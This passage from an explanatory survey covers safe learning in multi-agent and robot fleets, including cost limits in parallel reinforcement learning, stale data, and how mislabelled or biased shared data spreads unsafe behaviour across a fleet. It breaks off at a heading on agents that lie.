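Some algorithms keep every agent within a limit from the first round. In the safe version of the problem that Amani and Thrampoulidis study, each action has an expected cost that must not exceed a limit c. This cost is a weighted sum of the action's features, and the agents don't know the weights. They begin with one action they know is safe, with a cost c₀ below c. As they gather noisy measurements of cost, each agent keeps a set of weight vectors that fit the data and takes only actions that meet the limit for every vector in the set.

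With high probability, no agent then takes an unsafe action in any round, so violations do not multiply with the number of agents. A single failure probability covers the whole network, and the error bars widen only with the logarithm of the number of agents. The agents do earn less reward, because they must start near the known safe action and work outwards. The safety constraint multiplies the main regret term by 1 + 2/(c − c₀), where c − c₀ is how far the known action is below the limit. The factor is 5 if that gap is 0.5 and 21 if it is 0.1.

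These agents exchange messages only with their neighbours, so data takes several rounds to cross the network. According to the paper, the resulting loss grows only with the logarithm of N (for networks that are equally well connected), whereas the start-up term of Chan and colleagues grows with P itself. The logarithmic figure cannot be right for a very large fleet in its first rounds. All N agents start with the same information and so choose the same action. If that action is a poor one, the fleet's loss is proportional to N before the first message arrives. Once there are at least as many rounds as agents, this is no longer a problem, because √(NT) is then at least N and so is large enough to account for the loss.

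*Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall, 2025) defines safety relative to an existing policy whose average reward all the agents know. In every round, the expected reward must be at least 1 − α times that baseline, so with α at 0.2 it can be at most 20 per cent lower. A coordinator picks one agent at random, that agent chooses an action, and all N agents play it. They then average their observed rewards by exchanging messages with their neighbours, repeating the same action until the averaging finishes. Until they have enough data, they play the baseline action with a small random change.

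Averaging N noisy rewards divides the noise by √N, and the regret per agent falls by the same factor, apart from a communication cost that grows with log(NT). Multiplying by N gives the fleet's total regret, which is again √(NT).

The guarantee requires every agent's error bars to be correct, since the coordinator may pick any of them. Afsharrad and colleagues therefore allow each of the N agents a failure probability of δ/(2N), so by the union bound the chance that any of them fails is at most δ/2. The other half of δ covers their estimate of how long the cautious phase lasts. The error bars widen slowly as agents are added because N appears inside a logarithm. With δ at 1 per cent, going from one agent to 1,000 makes the noise part of the error bars wider by at most about half, while averaging makes it about 32 times narrower.

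In their simulations, the gain levelled off. With ten agents, the error in the estimated reward weights was about a third of a single agent's, as the 1/√N rule predicts. With 1,000 agents, it should have been about a thirtieth but was about a sixth, hardly better than with 100. This is probably because the error bars also contain terms for imperfect averaging and for the fitting method, which do not shrink as agents join.

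The expected reward stayed above the limit in simulated networks of 100 agents, but the limit applies only to the network's average, so the same few agents could do far worse than the rest in every round. Because all the agents play the same action, an error in the chosen agent's estimates also affects all of them at once.

### Making agents try different things

If all agents repeat the same trial, most of the results are redundant. In *Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning*, Dimakopoulou and Van Roy (2018) argue that agents learning together should react to new shared data, follow a plan long enough to learn from it, and try different things from one another. They use small simulated problems to show that common methods lack at least one of these properties.

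One problem has ten corridors, each five steps long, with an unknown reward at the end. An agent cannot switch corridors once it has chosen. A standard optimistic method sends each agent to the corridor with the highest plausible reward. Because the agents share their data, they all choose the same corridor until enough results come back. This method needed 100,000 agents to reach the regret per agent that a more varied method achieved with 100.

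Randomness alone does not solve this. In another problem, agents start in the middle of a line of 100 positions, with a large reward at one end and an equally large penalty at the other. Agents that made a new random guess about the right direction at every step wandered around the middle and reached neither end, and adding more agents did not help.

Dimakopoulou and Van Roy propose seed sampling as a remedy. Each agent draws a random seed once and keeps it, and the seed determines how the agent guesses what the shared data doesn't show. Agents with different seeds explore in different directions, each agent stays on course because its seed is fixed, and new data overrides the guesses. In a harder path-finding problem with 10,000 agents, the optimistic method had 49.9 per cent more regret than seed sampling, and a method that guessed afresh at every step had 191 per cent more.

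*Scalable Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (Dimakopoulou, Osband and Van Roy, 2018) extends the idea to neural networks. In its test, a simulated cart must swing a hanging pole upright and balance it near the centre of a track, with no reward until it succeeds. A hundred agents that followed a standard method and took a random action one time in ten never received any reward. Seeded agents learned the task quickly, even though they shared at most 30 networks.

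All these experiments measure reward, but diversity also affects harm. Suppose the 100 robots encounter ten new types of ramp, one of which is so slippery that any robot that tries it falls. The operator does not know how many types are dangerous and wants to test them all. If the whole fleet tries one type each morning, the tests take ten mornings, and on one of them 100 robots fall. If ten robots try each type, the tests take one morning and ten robots fall. Diversity makes some falls certain on the first morning, but it prevents the whole fleet from falling on the same morning.

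*Concurrent Reinforcement Learning with Aggregated States via Randomized Least Squares Value Iteration* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves a regret bound for a related method in full reinforcement learning, where actions affect later situations. Each agent adds its own random noise to the shared data before working out a policy. For N agents over K episodes, the bound on total regret grows as √(KN), so the bound per agent falls as 1/√N.

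That rate requires the fleet to keep all its data. To save memory, Chen and colleagues also analyse a version that keeps only the latest episode, and its bound grows as K√N. With 100 agents, 10,000 episodes and constants of one, discarding the older data raises the bound from 1,000 to 100,000. The bounds for 100 isolated agents that each keep all their own data would add up to 10,000. A fleet that keeps only the latest episode can therefore have a worse guarantee than agents that share nothing, when there are more episodes than agents.

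The regret total also excludes the algorithm's preliminary episode, in which all N agents act at random. This matters for a safety budget because that episode could be the most dangerous one on physical robots. The theorem covers only reward, so it sets no limit on harm.

### Letting a few agents go first

Starting with fewer agents can reduce the number of first mistakes made at the same time. In the ramp example, ten robots could each try a different type of ramp while the other 90 wait. One robot would then fall instead of ten, and the delay would be one morning.

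The formula of Chan and colleagues gives a rough idea of the savings over a longer trial. With constants of one and κ at 5, as before, compare two ways of collecting 2,500 results:

| | 100 robots at once | 5 scouts |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds needed | 25 | 500 |
| Start-up term | 500 | 25 |
| Learning term | 50 | 50 |
| Total violations | 550 | 75 |
| Violations per active robot | 5.5 | 15 |

The scouts collect the same amount of data with about a seventh of the violations, but they take 20 times as long. The other 95 robots lose 47,500 robot-rounds of work unless they can keep running an older policy. The violations also fall on fewer machines, or on the people near them, so a plan that meets the fleet budget can exceed each scout's budget.

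How many robots can safely join next depends on how often the scouts have tried each action. For a fixed list of actions, a doubling round can occur only if the fleet tries some action more often in that round than in all previous rounds together. Once the scouts have made at least 100 trials of every action the fleet will use, a round with 100 robots cannot be a doubling round. The operator can also expand in stages, to 10 robots, then 20, then 40, as long as every action a new batch might use has already been tried at least as many times as there are robots in that batch. This follows from the proof, but it has not been tested as a deployment rule.

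The closest experimental evidence comes from Dimakopoulou and Van Roy, whose agents started at random times. Late starters could benefit from what early starters had learned, but only if the early starters had tried different things. Under the optimistic method, late starters lacked the data to choose well because their predecessors had all tried the same thing. A small first group that runs the same policy could leave later agents with the same lack of data.

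Staggering helps most with mistakes that a few trials reveal. Suppose a ramp brings down only one robot in 100. By the earlier calculation for error bounds, it takes 299 trials to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one fall. Ten scouts, with one on each type of ramp, need 299 mornings for that, while 100 robots need 30. Both run the same number of trials on the bad ramp, so the expected number of falls there is about three either way. For a hazard this rare, staggering therefore prevents hardly any falls during testing and delays the discovery by most of a year.

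Scouts also learn only about the conditions they meet. Five robots that spend the summer in one flat district collect no data on ice or steep streets. When the remaining 95 meet their first frost on the same morning, they commit nearly as many violations as they would have without the scouts.

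## How is a cost limit enforced when thousands of simulated actors train one policy?

Simulated mistakes harm nobody, so designers can start thousands of actors at once without sending scouts first. Enforcing the cost limit then depends on measuring the current policy's total cost over a whole episode, but the learner usually changes the policy long before any episode ends.

### The training loop

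*Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Bharthulwar, Tao and Su, 2025) describes the usual training loop. Many copies of the environment run side by side, and an actor in each follows the current policy for a short stretch called a rollout. The learner pools the rollouts, works out which actions brought more reward than expected, adjusts the policy to favour them, and sends the new version to every actor. The actors then continue from where they stopped. Short rollouts allow frequent updates. On a cube-stacking task with 100-step episodes, rollouts of 8 to 16 steps matched or beat the final reward of long ones and reached that reward two to three times faster.

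An early version with a cost limit had only four actors. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles through Parallel Constrained Policy Optimization*, Wen, Duan and colleagues (2020) trained simulated cars to keep to a lane three metres wide at 50 kilometres an hour. Each car drove 16 steps with the shared policy before every update, and leaving the lane counted as a risk of 100. Sixteen steps are too few to show the long-run risk, so a separate network learned to predict it.

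The learner checked each car's samples separately. Samples counted as feasible if some small change to the policy could bring the predicted risk within the limit, and the learner updated the policy from feasible samples only. If no car had feasible samples, it changed the policy only to reduce risk. All four cars stayed in their lane throughout training in all five runs. They learned about 35 per cent faster than with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the method that Wen and colleagues extended. Cars trained without a limit left the lane several times.

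A drawback of this selection is that samples from a car in danger, which are often the most useful, could affect the policy only indirectly, through the networks that predict future reward and risk. The limit also allowed some collisions in a second task, where one policy steered three cars through a junction. A collision had a risk of 50 and the limit was 5, so, ignoring discounting, a policy could cause a collision in one episode out of ten and still meet the limit.

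### Updates arrive before episodes end

Lim and Yoo use episodes of 1,000 steps and rollouts of 10 steps. If all environments start together, one episode takes 100 updates, so each environment finishes only five episodes in a training run of 500 updates. Between episode endings, the learner has to reuse the last episode cost. Even a new cost is already out of date, because 100 successive policies each contributed ten steps to it. With 2,000 environments, starting them together led to average final costs of 55 on one task and 66 on another, against a limit of 25.

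Starting all the environments together also distorts what the policy learns. The first batch contains only the opening steps of the task, the next batch only the steps after those, and so on until the environments reset. Bharthulwar and colleagues found that the policy forgets the early part of the task while it trains on the later parts. On the cube task, using more than about 1,000 environments did not shorten training further. On a task where a humanoid robot carries a box to a table, training slowed sharply at 6,144 environments.

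Their remedy, staggered resets, advances each environment by a different number of steps before training begins, so that every batch covers the whole episode. With staggering, training time kept falling as the number of environments grew past 6,000. Staggering made little difference for a walking humanoid, because walkers fall at unpredictable times, which staggers their resets anyway.

Lim and Yoo realised that staggering also solves much of the cost problem. They divide 2,000 environments into 100 groups of 20. At any update, one group is running steps 1 to 10 of its episode, another is running steps 11 to 20, and so on up to step 1,000. The learner averages the cost within each group and adds up the 100 averages:

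estimated episode cost = (average cost in group 1) + … + (average cost in group 100).

If each group averages 0.25 over its ten steps, the estimate is 25. The current policy chose every action in that episode, although no single robot ran all of it. The learner gets a new estimate at every update.

### Leaving room for error

The estimate can still be wrong for two reasons. Each group contains only 20 robots, so a few lucky ones can make the policy look safer than it is. Also, although the current policy chose all the actions, older policies determined where the robots were when the ten steps began. If earlier policies kept well away from the hazards and the latest one passes close to them, the robots still start from safe places for the first few updates, and the measured cost is lower than it would be over a full episode under the new policy.

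Lim and Yoo therefore tighten the constraint. They require

Ĵ + β + ε ≤ b,

where Ĵ is the estimate, β an allowance for sampling error, ε an allowance for the mismatch in starting positions, and b the limit. With E environments, the sampling allowance is

β = √(2S² ln(2/δ) / E) + 7R ln(2/δ) / (3(E − 1)).

δ is the accepted chance that the allowance is too small, which Lim and Yoo set at 5 per cent. S measures how much costs differ between environments, after multiplying each ten-step cost by 100 to scale it to a full episode. R is the largest value one environment can contribute, which is 1,000 if every step can cost at most one. The term with S shrinks as 1/√E, and the term with R shrinks faster, as 1/E.

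In the main experiments, a simulated robot moves between goals in an arena with eight hazard zones, and each step inside a zone adds one to the cost. The next table covers the simpler of two robots, trained with CPO. The second column is calculated from the formula, with S set at 100 for illustration, and the other columns show Lim and Yoo's results, averaged over eight runs.

| Environments | β if S = 100 | Cost, not tightened | Cost, tightened | Reward, not tightened | Reward, tightened |
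|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10.4 | 27.1 | 13.9 | 14.6 | 7.6 |
| 4,000 | 6.4 | 26.3 | 20.0 | 17.3 | 13.4 |
| 8,000 | 4.1 | 27.0 | 21.2 | 21.2 | 18.8 |
| 16,000 | 2.7 | 25.7 | 22.7 | 23.1 | 22.3 |
| 32,000 | 1.8 | 25.1 | 23.1 | 23.8 | 23.4 |

Without tightening, the average cost ended slightly above 25 with every number of environments. The advertising plans of de Nijs and colleagues similarly overspent when their target was set exactly at the limit. With tightening, the average cost ended below 25 by roughly β. Tightening reduced the reward by about half with 2,000 environments and by less than 2 per cent with 32,000. Part of the rise in reward down the table comes from extra data, since every run had 500 updates and larger runs used larger batches.

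The second robot, which steers like a car, gave similar results. With 8,000 environments, tightening lowered its cost from 26.5 to 21.1 and its reward from 32.2 to 29.6.

The mismatch allowance contributed little. To calculate it, Lim and Yoo trained a network to estimate how much more or less likely each starting position would be under the current policy. Used alone, the allowance left costs between 25.7 and 27.1. They suggest testing it on tasks where starting positions depend more on earlier policies.

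Another estimate uses a network's predictions of future cost instead of the costs the robots incurred. Robots trained with it went over the limit in several settings even after tightening, because β compensates for too few samples but not for a network that predicts badly.

The theorem behind the test is narrower than readers might infer from the results. It assumes that ε is large enough, which a learned correction cannot guarantee. It also applies to the policy that collected the batch, which the learner changes immediately afterwards. With a 5 per cent chance of error at each of 500 updates, the union bound is far above one and so gives no assurance for the whole run. This last limit hardly matters for a simulator, because designers can test the final policy separately before they use it.

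Lim and Yoo also compared their approach with ordinary training, which uses a few environments and full episodes, for CPO and two other algorithms, TRPO-Lag and CRPO. TRPO-Lag raises a penalty on cost for as long as the cost is over the limit. CRPO improves reward when the estimated cost is within the limit and reduces cost otherwise. With 8,000 environments, the parallel runs reached similar rewards in much less time and kept cost closer to the limit. A simulated four-legged robot with limits on tilt, body height and foot timing earned more reward with 8,000 environments than with ordinary training.

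The reported training times have no unit, so only their ratios are informative. On the simpler robot's task, tightened training took 4.1 with 2,000 environments and 13.0 with 8,000. Tightening added about 1 per cent to the time of the 8,000-environment run. Extending the rollouts of 2,000 environments to 40 steps produced batches as large as those from 8,000 environments, but training took 16.2 and the reward was 16.4 instead of 18.8. For the same batch size, adding environments therefore worked better than lengthening rollouts.

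### Actors that fall behind the learner

In this loop every actor waits for the new policy before it moves again. Many large systems save time by letting actors continue while the learner works, so some data comes from policy versions the learner has already replaced. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) defines the delay as the learner's current version number minus the version that produced the data. If the learner is at version 50 and a rollout came from version 42, the delay is eight. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the delay that builds up while an actor generates data from the delay that builds up while finished data waits for the learner.

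Small delays are usually tolerable, but large ones can ruin training. In *Stale but Stable* (2026), a run with a delay of one held a test score of about 0.30. An otherwise identical run with a delay of eight peaked near 0.34 and then fell to about 0.14. *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* (2026) simulated actors that used policies up to 30 versions old. These actors often took actions the learner had since learned to avoid.

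*Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the common remedies. Engineers can keep the delay short, limit how far old data may move the policy, or reweight the data. Reweighting counts an action twice if the current policy is twice as likely to take it as the old policy was. It cannot help with actions that the old policy never took, because there are no samples of them to reweight.

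These experiments measured reward or error rather than cost, but old data would also distort cost estimates. Suppose the policy's true cost rises by 0.5 with each update. Data that is eight updates old then underestimates the cost by 4, about as much as the sampling allowance for 8,000 environments in the table. Adding environments would not reduce this error, because they would all be measuring the old policy.

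### Safer policies leave less to learn from

A policy that reaches a limit of 25 violations per 1,000 steps gives the learner 500 violations to study in a batch of 20,000 steps. When the limit is zero, the learner can have too few to study. *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem as a "safety paradox": as a policy gets safer, it produces fewer violations, so the learner's estimate of danger gets worse, which makes the policy less safe.

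Their learner estimates danger with the function

F(x) = E(γ^N),

where N is the number of steps from state x until the first violation and γ is slightly below one. With γ at 0.97, a certain violation in ten steps gives a value of 0.74, and one in 100 steps gives 0.05. Yang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the relative error of this estimate that grows with the variance of N. They then prove that, in states far from a violation but bound to reach one eventually, a safer policy has a larger variance.

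A random walk shows why. Let a robot start ten paces from a cliff and step towards it with probability p and away from it otherwise. If p is 0.9, it reaches the edge after 12.5 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7. If p is 0.6, the average is 50 steps and the standard deviation is 35. The second robot is safer, but a handful of its walks says much less about when it will fall. (Yang and colleagues use the same example, but they multiply the variance by the square of the distance where it should be the distance itself. This exaggerates the effect without changing its direction.)

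The estimate is a plain average of independent samples, so with enough of them it converges on the true value. One term in their error bound does not shrink with more trajectories, but it comes from the approximations in the proof and is not a limit on the estimate itself. If one step in 100,000 is a violation, a batch of 20,000 steps contains a violation about once in five updates, while 32,000 environments with ten-step rollouts produce about three per update. Parallel simulation therefore delays the paradox, but each tenfold drop in the violation rate requires roughly ten times as much data to see the same number of violations.

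Yang and colleagues prefer to create violations deliberately, by training a second policy to break the constraint while behaving as much like the main policy as possible. When the learner classifies more than 95 per cent of recent states as safe, the second policy collects half the data, and reweighting corrects for the difference between the two policies. The total amount of data stays the same.

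Across 14 simulated tasks, the second policy raised the share of violating samples about tenfold in most cases, and the estimates of danger became more accurate. On one navigation task, the average number of violating steps per episode fell from 0.61 to 0.09, with a loss of about 3 per cent of the reward. On a one-legged hopping robot, the average fell from 2.2 to 0.3. Yang and colleagues intend the method for simulators only, because the second policy would crash physical robots by design.

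### Limiting cost while collecting data

A policy can finish within its limit after spending most of training far above it. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) introduces eight simulated tasks, which run at up to a million steps per second on one graphics processor, and compares seven safe learning methods on them. For one task, in which a humanoid had to walk without exceeding a speed limit, it tracks the violations of four methods during training. All four ended within the cost limit, but three had exceeded it along the way, one of them by more than the entire budget on average.

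The final results were also mixed, with methods ending within the limit on 25 to 96 per cent of tasks across three difficulty levels. The method with the lowest share came from Sootla's group and, like the safety state z, lets the agent observe its remaining budget, so observing the budget is evidently not enough to make a policy keep to it.

In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) also try to limit cost during data collection. Their method, COX-Q, learns from stored past data, so it needs fewer new trials. It explores by shifting each action away from the one the trained policy would take, choosing the direction and size of the shift separately.

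When the predicted cost is within the limit, the shift goes towards higher predicted reward. When it is over the limit, COX-Q looks for a direction that improves reward without raising cost. The size of the shift depends on the remaining budget. If the predicted cost is 4, the limit is 5, and each unit of shift adds 0.5 to the cost, the shift can be at most two units. COX-Q also reduces the maximum shift when recent measured costs have been too high.

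For four simulated walking robots with speed limits, the cost during data collection stayed near or below the limit from the middle of training onward. On navigation tasks, where robots rarely touch a hazard, the early cost predictions were too low and the robots exceeded the limit. The special exploration rule made little difference on these tasks. Li and colleagues conclude that poor cost estimates are the main obstacle when violations are rare, which fits the safety paradox.

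They also trained simulated cars in three traffic situations with one run per method, then tested each policy in 2,000 episodes per situation. The next table adds up the results from the three situations. Unsafe events are collisions and departures from the road.

| Method | Unsafe events during training | Collisions in 6,000 tests | Tests that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| COX-Q | 4,582 | 132 | 5 |
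| Optimistic exploration without the cost rule | 10,641 | 143 | 985 |
| CAL, an earlier method with cautious cost estimates | 3,958 | 245 | 19 |

COX-Q had fewer than half as many unsafe events in training as similar exploration without the cost rule. CAL had even fewer, but its final policy collided nearly twice as often as COX-Q's. Each method was run only once, so the smaller differences could be luck.

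No method came close to the nominal cost limit in these driving tasks. Li and colleagues set the limit at 0.01 per episode and assigned a cost of 10 to each unsafe event. Ignoring discounting, that allows one event in 1,000 episodes. At the junction where COX-Q did best in training, its final policy still had 14 events in 2,000 episodes. Li and colleagues expected costs to stay above the limit while the cars collected data, and chose such a strict limit to stress-test the exploration rule.

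### The same arithmetic on physical machines

More robots would also make the cost estimate more accurate on physical machines, because the formula for β is the same, but every violation in the sample would be real. At a cost of 25 per 1,000 steps, 2,000 robots making 500 updates from ten-step rollouts would produce 250,000 violating steps. Using 32,000 robots would reduce β from about 10 to about 2 but increase the number of violating steps to 4 million.

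Physical training turns the main advantage of parallel simulation into a disadvantage. Lim and Yoo found that their parallel runs took less time but generally earned less reward than ordinary training on full episodes for the same total number of steps. Extra steps are easy to produce in a simulator, but each step by a physical fleet adds exposure to risk, so a method that saves hours by using more steps uses up the safety budget faster.

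## How does shared data spread unsafe behaviour, and what stops it?

Physical fleets pool their robots' data to learn from fewer trials, so one wrong record can mislead every robot.

Faults can spread through shared learning in four ways. Somebody may mislabel or falsify experience that goes into the common store. The learner may produce a bad policy and send it to every robot. The fleet may share a wrong estimate of which actions are safe. Data from a place with one set of rules may also train robots that work under another. (Faults already in the robots' common software are a different problem, because they reach every robot without any learning.)

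### Three fleets that learn on the job

Three projects from 2026 ran learning fleets of two-armed robots made by AgiBot, whose staff took part in the research. The robots shared a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. They uploaded each finished episode to a central learner, which kept updating the model and sending out new versions.

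*SOP* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, January 2026) trained ten robots to restock shelves, fold laundry and assemble boxes. In restocking, the only task for which it varied the fleet size, the success rate after three hours was 0.805 with one robot and 0.925 with four. Four robots reached 0.8 in 72 minutes, compared with 174 minutes for one.

*Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, May 2026) used 16 robots on eight tasks, from restocking to brewing tea. A policy that only imitated human demonstrations scored 0.76 on average. Training on stored data raised this to 0.88, and four hours of learning on the robots raised it to 0.95.

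Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues used up to 96 robots in a scheme they call Collective Experience Learning (*Learning from Fleet Experience*, October 2026). On their longest task, packing a phone and its accessories into a box, success rose from 79.2 to 98.3 per cent. They measured this in 120 trials on two robots that had supplied no training data.

The projects differ most in how they use failures:

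| | 10 robots (January) | 16 robots (May) | 96 robots (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of failures | A person takes over, and the learner imitates the correction | A failed run earns no reward, which lowers the estimated value of the actions that led to it | A failed run serves only as a search query for relevant successes |
| New policy sent out | Every 25 training steps | Every 50 | Every 500 |
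| Main measurements | Success, episodes per hour | Success, time per episode | Success, equipment faults |
| Limit on harm | None | None | None |

Pan and colleagues also tried a method that learns from failed runs by estimating whether each movement turned out better than expected. It performed worse than imitating corrections, especially at restocking.

None of the three projects kept a separate count of harm. Wang and colleagues state that their method "does not explicitly model execution safety". In the 96-robot run, operators monitored the robots' safety, and the scoring rules for test trials counted some mishaps as failures, such as knocking over a vase or poking the table. But a poked table received the same label as a badly placed screw, so a success rate of 98.3 per cent doesn't measure how often the robots did damage or how serious it was.

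Measures of speed can penalise caution. Wang and colleagues cut the average time for long tasks by about 24 seconds, which they attribute partly to less hesitation and fewer retries. That is an improvement when the table is empty, but some hesitation is useful when a person's hand is nearby.

### How one false label changes the fleet's policy

This example is invented, but its steps and settings come from the 96-robot system. Suppose robot 12 puts the lid on a phone box crookedly, forces it down and cracks the phone inside. The operator sees a closed box and records a success.

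1. Robot 12 sends the learner the whole episode, about 3,500 time steps of images and movements, with the false label attached.
2. The learner stores it among the successes. Each of its training processes keeps the latest 350,000 time steps, or about 100 episodes of this length, so the false success makes up about 1 per cent of one store.
3. Robot 40 also puts its lid on crookedly, and the lid falls off. The operator correctly records a failure. The learner takes about three seconds from just before the end of that episode and searches the store for successes with similar images and joint positions. Few real successes include a crooked lid, so robot 12's episode is likely to be among the ten closest matches.
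4. The learner now samples the matching movements more often. New data starts with a weight of 0.5. Each search reduces every weight by 12 per cent and adds one to any one-second piece of movement that lies entirely within a match. After five searches that all return it, robot 12's piece has a weight of 4.2. A piece of the same age that never matched has 0.26, so the learner samples robot 12's piece 16 times as often.
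5. The learner trains the policy to reproduce the movements it samples, then sends the new version to the robots. They become more likely to force a crooked lid.
6. The newly damaged boxes also look like successes from outside. If the operators keep missing the cracks, many robots now supply the same bad example.

This system is more vulnerable to failures mislabelled as successes than its rule against imitating failures suggests, because its search selects successes that resemble a failure. A mislabelled failure often resembles another failure more closely than a real success does.

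Correct labels from step 6 onwards would stop new bad examples from entering the store. The old bad example stays until newer successes replace it, and even then the policy keeps what it has learned until further training changes it.

A single false label probably has little effect, and scattered mistakes partly cancel out. If 20 per cent of episodes fail and operators mislabel one failure in 20 as a success, about 1.2 per cent of the stored successes are false. Damage operators cannot see is worse, because they mislabel it every time and the false labels all reinforce the same movement.

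Correctly labelled data can still do harm if it comes from too narrow a source. Chao Yu and colleagues used corrections from human operators to prepare a starting policy for a fleet of robots, before the fleet learned on its own. When all the corrections came from one robot, success at assembling a stool fell from 63.3 to 1.7 per cent on the test robots. They suggest that the policy had adapted to that robot's surroundings and its operator's habits.

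A false success spreads differently in the 16-robot system, which estimates how likely each situation is to end in success. To keep rare successes from disappearing into an average, it uses a high percentile of the estimates for its stored actions. Suppose ten stored actions in one situation each have an estimated value of 0.2, and false labels raise some of them to 0.9:

| Actions with false labels | Average | Percentile used by the learner |
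|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| 1 of 10 | 0.27 | 0.2 |
| 2 of 10 | 0.34 | 0.9 |

With the published settings, the learner uses roughly the 87th or 88th percentile in this example, so one false label in ten doesn't change its estimate, but two in ten make a poor situation look excellent. A real network smooths its estimates, so the change would be less abrupt.

Learners also differ in how they treat surprising data. The ten-robot system takes between 20 and 80 per cent of its training data for each task from new experience, and takes more when the policy predicts that experience badly. This speeds up learning, but it could give extra weight to a burst of corrupted episodes. Chao Yu and colleagues instead discarded the worst-predicted samples in each batch of human corrections. They concede that a badly predicted action isn't necessarily wrong. Their method might discard a rare but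 correct escape from danger along with the errors.

### A bad update reaches every robot

In the 16-robot system, a finished episode typically took 41 seconds to reach the learner, and a new policy took 38 seconds to reach the robots. Corrections and mistakes can therefore both reach the whole fleet within minutes. None of the three papers describes a safety test that a new policy must pass before the robots load it.

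Updates can make a policy much worse without any false labels. Chao Yu and colleagues repeated the phone-packing experiment with fleets of different sizes, always starting from the policy that succeeded 79.2 per cent of the time:

| Robots supplying data | Success after training |
|---|---|
| 4 | 50.8% |
| 8 | 70.8% |
| 16 | 86.7% |
| 32 | 92.5% |
| 64 | 95.0% |
| 96 | 98.3% |

They suggest the small fleets had too few successes to cover all the ways a run could go wrong. Together, the 96 robots completed about 24 episodes a minute. If all 96 had run the policy trained by four robots, failures would have risen from about five a minute to about twelve.

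A test before release would catch a drop of that size, but rare harm is harder to detect. As calculated earlier, it takes 299 episodes without an accident to be 95 per cent confident that accidents happen less than once in 100 episodes. Ten robots that take four minutes per episode would need about two hours to run them.

Waiting longer between updates need not slow learning much, which may leave some time for testing. In an experiment with 16 robots, sending out a new policy every 500 training steps led to 86.7 per cent success, compared with 75 per cent for every 100 steps and 80 per cent for every 1,500.

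A test should also look at individual robots. In the 96-robot run, robots 3 and 4 succeeded in most of their episodes, while robots 6 and 7 failed in most of theirs.

### Equipment faults in the 96-robot run

The 96-robot run lasted almost seven hours, not counting a lunch break. Chao Yu and colleagues recorded 30 equipment faults on 22 robots. Some faults affected several robots together, as when a computer ran out of memory and stopped four robots within two minutes. If faults that began together are counted as one event, events occurred every 22 minutes on average.

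Of the 30 faults, 19 began in computers or the network and nine in hardware such as joints and batteries. In the other two, the robot was not ready to run. The faults interrupted work, and the paper does not report whether any caused a collision or an injury.

The fleet lost 1.3 per cent of its working time to the faults, because the system restarted only the affected robot's control program. That robot lost its unfinished episode, and the others kept working. In the ten minutes after a typical event, the fleet completed 99 per cent as many episodes as in the ten minutes before. In a replay of the recorded data, stopping the whole fleet for ten minutes after every event would have cut the number of episodes by about a quarter.

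The restarts created a less obvious danger. The robots get their movement commands from computers in a distant data centre, so a command can arrive after the program that requested it has crashed and been replaced. The robot would then act on an outdated image of the scene. The episode would also pair that movement with the wrong image, and the learner would train on the mismatched pair without any error message.

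To prevent this, the system gives every program its own identity and attaches that identity to each message. A new program discards any command meant for the old one. This check ensures that a record is complete and comes from the right robot, but the record's label can still be false.

### More data can make a wrong estimate look certain

Fleets can also share an estimate of danger, such as the safety critic of Bharadhwaj and colleagues, which predicts how likely an action is to end in failure. Pooling data makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct any bias in it, however much data the fleet collects.

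Suppose a fleet may use a ramp only if the chance of a fall is below 20 per cent. The true chance is 21 per cent, but one robot in ten has a broken fall sensor that always records a safe crossing, so the fleet measures about 18.9 per cent. After 100 crossings, the usual error bars run from about 11 to 27 per cent, and a cautious fleet stays off the ramp. After 10,000 crossings, they narrow to between 18.1 and 19.7 per cent, so the fleet wrongly concludes that the ramp is within the limit.

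Amani and Thrampoulidis's algorithm lets agents take an action only when the error bars show it to be safe, but it would make this mistake too, because its guarantee assumes that cost measurements are noisy but correct on average. Comparing the robots would reveal the fault, since a robot with a working sensor would almost certainly record at least one fall in 100 crossings. The operator can make that comparison only if the records show which robot supplied each measurement.

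### Robots that work under different rules

Agents can learn violations even from accurate data if the rules differ from place to place. A delivery robot in one city may finish its route quickly by driving on the pavement, which is allowed there. If the fleet shares that robot's policy with robots in a city that bans them from pavements, the same behaviour becomes a violation.

Jin, Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *Federated Reinforcement Learning with Constraint Heterogeneity*, study agents that each observe the reward but only one of the constraints. The aim is to learn a single policy that satisfies every constraint. In federated learning, agents share what they learn from their data but not the data itself.

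Each agent i improves its own copy of the policy by maximising

J_r(π)/N + λ_i (d_i − J_i(π)),

where N is the number of agents, J_r(π) the expected reward, J_i(π) the expected cost under the agent's own rule, and d_i the limit on that cost. The penalty weight λ_i rises while the cost is over the limit and falls while it is under. (The published pseudocode has this sign reversed.) After a few updates the agents average their policies and start again from the result. The N formulas add up to a single objective that contains the reward once and every rule.

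Jin and colleagues prove that one version of the method approaches the best policy that satisfies all the rules. Its error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T over T updates. They give no such proof for the deep neural network version, which they tested on small control problems such as balancing a pole.

The proof leaves three gaps for a safety budget. Between averaging rounds, each agent considers only its own rule, so its policy can drift towards breaking the other rules. Averaging can also turn two safe policies into an unsafe one. If one policy steers ten degrees left around a bollard and another steers ten degrees right, their average drives straight into it. The proof shows that both problems fade with enough updates, but it does not limit the violations along the way.

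The proof also assumes that some policy can satisfy every rule with room to spare. Every robot then obeys every city's rules, so a pavement ban in one city keeps robots off pavements everywhere. If one city requires driving on the left and another on the right, no policy can satisfy both rules. The designer then has to let the policy observe the robot's location, or train a separate policy for each city.

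### Agents that lie

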